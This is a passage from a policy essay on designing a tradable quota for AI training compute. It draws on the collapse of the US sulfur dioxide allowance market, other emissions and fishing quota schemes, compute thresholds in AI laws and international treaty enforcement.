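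Allowances issued before 2010 would still have covered a full ton each, so owners had a strong reason to save them. Owners had known roughly what to expect since EPA published a draft in December 2003. The price at EPA's annual auction rose from $273 in 2004 to $703 in 2005, and the market price passed $1,200 later that year.

Fuel supply problems, as well as the rule, pushed up the price of allowances. In May 2005 track failures hit both railways that carried coal out of the Powder River Basin, and by December low-sulfur coal in the Midwest cost three times as much as a year earlier. Some plants switched back to higher-sulfur coal and needed more allowances. Hurricanes Katrina and Rita also disrupted the supply of natural gas. After consulting power companies and brokers, EPA concluded that the allowance price had temporarily risen above what market fundamentals could explain. The price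 fell as fuel supplies recovered, EPA agreed to re-examine the rule, and traders began to expect a legal challenge to succeed.

### How the market collapsed

North Carolina and several power companies challenged the rule, and on 11 July 2008 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, struck it down in *State of North Carolina v. EPA*. The court objected to trading across the whole region because the law required each state to stop its own harmful pollution. Under the rule, plants in Alabama could in theory have bought enough allowances to keep polluting a county in North Carolina as much as before. EPA's modelling suggested that plants affecting North Carolina would cut their emissions anyway, but the judges said the rule had to guarantee those cuts.

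The judges also rejected EPA's state limits. EPA had based them on Title IV allocations, which Congress had designed for acid rain using 1980s data, and had not explained how those allocations related to fine particles. EPA said it wanted to preserve a successful market, but that was not a purpose of the law it was using.

The court's last objection matters most for a compute quota. Under Title IV, allowances are not property, and "the United States" may limit or end them. EPA had treated them as something it could devalue, but the court ruled that "no statute confers authority on EPA to terminate or limit Title IV allowances".

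The price fell from $315 to $115 that day, so a company with 100,000 banked allowances lost $20 million. In December the court let the rule stay in force until EPA replaced it. According to ELR's summary of the decision, *North Carolina v. EPA* (2008), the court did so because removing the rule would have weakened environmental protection in the meantime. Prices still kept falling, because it was clear that EPA could not keep unlimited trading between states.

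The replacement, the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule of 2011, gave each state its own limit and issued new allowances. It put the states into two groups, and plants could trade within their state and, to a limited degree, with plants in other states in their group. Suppose a plant holds 20,000 Title IV allowances but may emit only 8,000 tons under the new rule. It has 12,000 allowances it can't use, and nobody wants to buy them because its neighbours have spare ones too.

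The table shows prices from the spot auction, which sells allowances usable in the same year. Prices up to 2009 are from Schmalensee and Stavins. Later prices are from EPA's *2010 SO2 Allowance Auction* and its counterparts for 2011, 2012, 2014, 2025 and 2026.

| Auction | Price per allowance | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $273 | EPA had published its draft rule |
| 2005 | $703 | The final rule was two months away |
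| 2008 | $390 | The court was about to hear the case |
| 2009 | $70 | The court had ruled against EPA |
| 2010 | $36.20 | EPA was preparing a replacement |
| 2011 | $2.00 | EPA had proposed separate state limits |
| 2012 | $0.56 | EPA had made those limits final |
| 2014 | $0.35 | The new limits were still tied up in court |
| 2025 | $0.01 | They had been in force for ten years |
| 2026 | No bids | |

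In 2012 the winning bidders included several groups from an environmental economics course at Bates College. In 2025 a single bidder bought all 125,000 spot allowances for $1,250. Nobody bid in the latest auction, on 31 March 2026, so it produced no price.

The programme is still law, and plants must hold an allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emit. EPA's *Key Program Dates & Contacts* lists 1 July 2026 as the agency's deadline for recording allowances for 2056. Emissions stayed far below the cap, so the collapse in allowance prices hurt allowance holders but not public health. Schmalensee and Stavins worry that it will make investors less likely to trust the next market a government creates.

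### Caps that started too high

The sulfur cap became too loose with age. Two other markets were too loose from the start.

RECLAIM, the Los Angeles market, was supposed to cut nitrogen oxides by 70 percent between 1994 and 2003. Southern California was in a recession when it began, so in the first two years the regulator gave facilities room to recover by issuing permits for about 40 to 60 percent more than they emitted. EPA later looked for an economic analysis justifying such a large margin and found none. Permits were so cheap that many plants put off installing pollution controls. The regulator lowered the cap each year as planned, and when demand for electricity jumped in 2000, those plants had neither the controls nor enough permits.

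The European carbon market opened in 2005 with caps that each national government had proposed for its own industry. Governments had little verified data and relied heavily on companies' own estimates. The first audited figures, published in 2006, showed that companies had received more permits than they needed, and the permit price fell by more than half within weeks. Companies couldn't carry permits from this trial phase into the next, so the permits were nearly worthless by the end of 2007. The EU later tightened the cap, and Christoph notes that the emissions it covers have since fallen by roughly 47 percent.

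A compute regulator would face the same problem, because leading developers don't publish the training compute of their models. The regulator could collect a year of audited figures before setting a cap, but if algorithms improved sixfold in that year, the figures would be badly out of date by the time the cap took effect. A trial of perhaps three months, with a low provisional cap, would reduce the delay. If the regulator promised to correct the cap once it had good data, developers would also have a reason to supply that data.

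### Who can change the thresholds in AI laws?

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the law's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP through a delegated act, without a new vote on the law itself. The law lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. The European Parliament and the member states have three months to object, and can extend that to six. The Commission can also decide that a particular model below the threshold poses systemic risk, which brings it under the same duties as models above it.

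California's SB 53 is less flexible. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions each year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can change the 10²⁶ threshold.

If training becomes six times as efficient each year, a given amount of compute can do about 1.6 times as much training after three months and 2.4 times as much after six. The European procedure could therefore keep a threshold roughly up to date, but it would be slow for a quota that needs a cut every quarter. California's procedure would be slower, since a year could pass before the department made a recommendation.

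Lowering a threshold is also politically easier than cutting a quota, because it adds paperwork for developers below the old threshold but doesn't take away permits that anyone has paid for.

An American quota law would need to name the agency that can cut the quota, state explicitly that the agency may reduce permits it has already issued, and specify whether holders get any compensation. EPA lost in court in 2008 even though judges then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so a regulator that tried to cut compute permits under a vaguely worded law would probably have a weaker case than EPA did.

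### Certainty or flexibility

Chan et al. (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance-Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments*, blame the inflexibility of Title IV for the market's demise. They recognize that fixed rules make planning cheaper for power companies, whose equipment lasts for decades, but that a regulator needs to be able to change the rules as it learns more about costs and dangers. They think Congress gave too much weight to certainty, partly because it did not trust EPA. A fixed cap was also part of what Congress offered in 1990, and utilities might have demanded more in return for accepting allowances that EPA could cut at will.

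AI developers need less certainty about the future cap than power companies did under the Acid Rain Program. A training run lasts months, so the developer mainly needs to know that the permits will remain valid until the run ends. Data centres take years to pay for themselves, but under a quota on research, developers could still use the chips to serve customers.

How the regulator tightens the cap also affects permit holders. Those who had saved allowances made money when traders expected EPA to tighten the limit through those allowances, but the allowances became worthless when EPA instead used separate rules with separate allowances. A compute regulator that wanted developers to trust its permits would therefore tighten the cap only through its existing permits.

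Congress could write a schedule of cuts into the law, as it did in 1990 for the cut that took effect in 2000. Cutting the cap by 36 percent every quarter would offset sixfold algorithmic progress a year. After two years, the cap would be four times tighter than intended if progress were only threefold a year, and about seven times too loose if it were 16-fold. The law could let the regulator adjust each cut within set limits, which would still give developers a rough idea of what to expect.

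Chan et al. mention a proposal for a minimum price at EPA's auctions. If bids had fallen below it because pollution control was cheap, EPA would have sold fewer allowances, tightening the cap without a vote. The same automatic trigger could fail for compute. With cleaner coal, power plants needed fewer allowances, so the price fell. Better algorithms let a developer do more with each permit, which could make permits more valuable and raise their price just when the cap most needed tightening. A trigger for compute would have to use measured training efficiency instead, which developers have reasons to hide.

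The regulator could issue permits that expire after one quarter and choose a new total for the next. Companies then couldn't save permits for one enormous run, or build up a stock that a later cut could wipe out. The price would be less stable, as it was in the trial phase of the European carbon market, because spare permits would be worthless at the end of the quarter. Training runs longer than three months would need an exception, such as letting the company buy all the permits at the start.

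New Zealand has defined fishing quotas both as fixed amounts and as percentages of a cap. In 1986 it gave fishing companies permanent rights to catch a fixed tonnage. When scientists found that some stocks, including orange roughy, could not support the catch, the government would have had to buy rights back at great expense. In 1990 it redefined each right as a percentage of whatever total it set for the year. A developer with 10 percent of a 10²⁷ FLOP cap could likewise use 10²⁶ FLOP, and 6.4 × 10²⁵ after the cap was cut by 36 percent, while its share stayed the same. Percentages seem the best basis for a cap that has to keep falling, though permanent shares would also entrench today's leaders unless part of each share was auctioned again each year.

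An agency given the power to cut the cap could also end up with the power to raise it. With so few companies regulated, each would gain a lot from persuading the agency to do so. Congress could let the agency lower the cap on its own but require a vote in Congress to raise it. A mistaken cut would then take much longer to reverse.

### When several governments have to agree

Eleven senators opposed the 1990 law, but their states still had to obey it. A treaty binds only the countries that accept it, so each must prefer joining to staying out. This makes it much harder to agree on how to divide the permits.

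Researchers working with Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about 75 percent of the computing power in their dataset of AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15 percent in China. If the two countries divided 100 permits in that proportion, the United States would get 83. Equal shares would give it 50, and shares by population about 20. This choice would matter more than it did for power plants, where trading made the initial division largely unimportant, because neither government is likely to sell its main rival the right to train a stronger model. Companies would probably trade only within their own country, under a national total that the treaty fixed.

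Each government would then have to measure its own developers' compute and punish violations, and might be tempted to go easy on them. In the trial phase of the EU's emissions trading scheme, national governments were generous to their own industries. The EU replaced the national caps with a single one in 2013, which it could do because its members already shared a legislature, an executive and a court. The United States and China do not. If countries recognised one another's audits, as Christoph suggests, a lenient auditor in one country would weaken the cap in all of them.

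Penalties are weaker between countries too. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, a country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus a further 30 percent of the excess. Canada was heading for a large shortfall and announced in 2011 that it would leave. A compute treaty could have a stronger sanction. A few countries make nearly all advanced chips and the equipment to produce them, and they could cut off supplies to a country that broke the rules. That would deter most countries, but it would have less effect on China, which makes some of its own chips, and very little on the United States, which designs most of the world's chips.

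The power to change the cap is the hardest for governments to share. Ratifying a treaty amendment usually takes years. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has a quicker procedure. If its members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds all members six months after they receive formal notice. Six months is still long enough for training to become 2.4 times as efficient. Governments could write a schedule of cuts into a compute treaty from the start and vote only to correct the schedule. A country that expected to lose such a vote could still withdraw and keep its chips.
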